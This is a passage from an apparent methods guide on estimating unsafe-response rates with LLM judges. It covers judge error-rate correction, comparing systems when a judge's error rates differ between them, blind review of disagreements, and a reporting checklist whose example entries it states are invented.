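*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this approach with a model's stated confidence. The confidence only has to separate outputs with different error rates, so a fitted model that inflates every probability can still guide sampling well. On SafeRLHF, Shen and colleagues divided responses by the judge's confidence and restricted the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. With few human labels, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

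### Comparing two systems

If a judge has the same error rates on every system, raw unsafe rates rank the systems correctly even without reference labels. If the judge flips 5% of labels, for example, true unsafe rates of 2% and 4% are measured as 6.8% and 8.6%, which keeps the order but understates the twofold difference. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ranking is correct for two labels, assuming the judge does better than chance. With three or more score levels, judge scores alone can't in general establish the order, however many are collected.

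The assumption that a judge has the same error rates for both models being compared is a strong one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the biology answers of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts placed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates widened this apparent gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

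The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The gap between the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it accepted was only .09 for Gemma, compared with .38 for Qwen. The rate correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies every mistake. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

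A safety judge could make a similar error if it detects harm in an older system's blunt answers but misses it in a newer system's polite ones. The newer system would then look safer than it is. Evaluators should therefore have experts label responses from both systems and compare the judge's error rates on each before interpreting the difference in safety scores.

High agreement with people doesn't remove the risk of false positives. Arawjo ran significance tests on simulated judge scores and found that, for many measures of agreement, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias can produce a statistically significant difference when a judge's scores have little noise.

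### Reviewing disagreements

Cases where the grader's verdict differs from the fitted model's prediction are a good place to look for mistakes, because at least one of the two must be wrong. If the model matches 85% of 800 verdicts, there are 120 such cases. But reviewing only these cases misses every error that the grader and the model share, including any bias the model has copied.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) has a good design for this kind of review. It covers a benchmark of database queries, some of which had suspect reference answers. Human reviewers checked all 73 questions that an earlier analysis had flagged and two random groups of 40 unflagged questions each. The researchers fixed the decision rule before anyone labelled a question and withheld information that would have revealed which group a question came from.

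A safety team could mix the 120 disagreements with 80 randomly chosen agreements and hide both the verdicts and the predictions from the reviewers. Suppose the reviewers find that the grader was wrong in 48 of the disagreements and in four of the 80 agreements. Four in 80 is 5%, and at that rate there would be about 34 errors among all 680 agreements. The grader's estimated error rate is (48 + 34) ÷ 800, or about 10%. Counting only the errors found in the disagreements would give 6%. The estimate of 34 is rough, since four errors in 80 are compatible with anything from about 9 to 84 errors in 680.

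Reviewers should be able to answer "uncertain". *Counting the Uncounted* set aside 15 uncertain reports instead of forcing a label on them. A safety team can calculate the result twice, counting the uncertain responses first as safe and then as unsafe. If the two results lead to different decisions, the written policy probably needs to be clearer.

When the grader was wrong, the team can correct the label. When the model was wrong, the team should look for coding mistakes and missing features, then refit the model. If the team uses the review to correct the overall rate, it has to count each error found among the agreements 8.5 times (680 ÷ 80), because the 80 reviewed agreements represent all 680.

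### What to report

According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommend that evaluators give confidence intervals and reduce judge errors, but such guidelines often don't specify which method to use. Fiedler's checklist is more specific. It calls for reporting the calibration design, the judge's error rates and the sources of uncertainty behind each interval, and for making weaker claims when the judge is poor. The checklist below also covers repeats, fitted models and reviews. Its entries are invented.

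| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Share of one system's responses to 11,000 requests that the expert panel would call unsafe |
| Grader and settings | Model version, full prompt, temperature and output format |
| Missing verdicts | 12 malformed replies, counted separately |
| Verdict used | One per response (or the average of several, a majority vote, or a fitted model's prediction with its cut-off) |
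| Repeatability | Two verdicts differed on 9.5% of 1,000 repeated responses |
| Fitted model, if used | Four features coded in separate calls, 800 verdicts on 200 requests, 85% match on held-out requests against a ceiling of 90% to 95% |
| Reference labels | Two toxicologists independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen responses and resolved their disagreements |
| Grader's error rates | Detection 95% (interval about 75% to 100%), false alarms 5% (about 4% to 7%) |
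| Result | 6.8% raw, 2.0% after adjustment by PPI++ (95% interval 1.2% to 2.8%) |
| What the interval covers | Sampling of responses and expert labels, but not changes in the prompt's wording |
| Comparison with another system | 1,000 expert labels for each system, with the judge's error rates given separately |
| Review | 120 disagreements and 80 agreements, reviewed blind, with the number of labels changed |
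| Decisions made in advance | The limit for passing, the cut-off and the treatment of uncertain cases |
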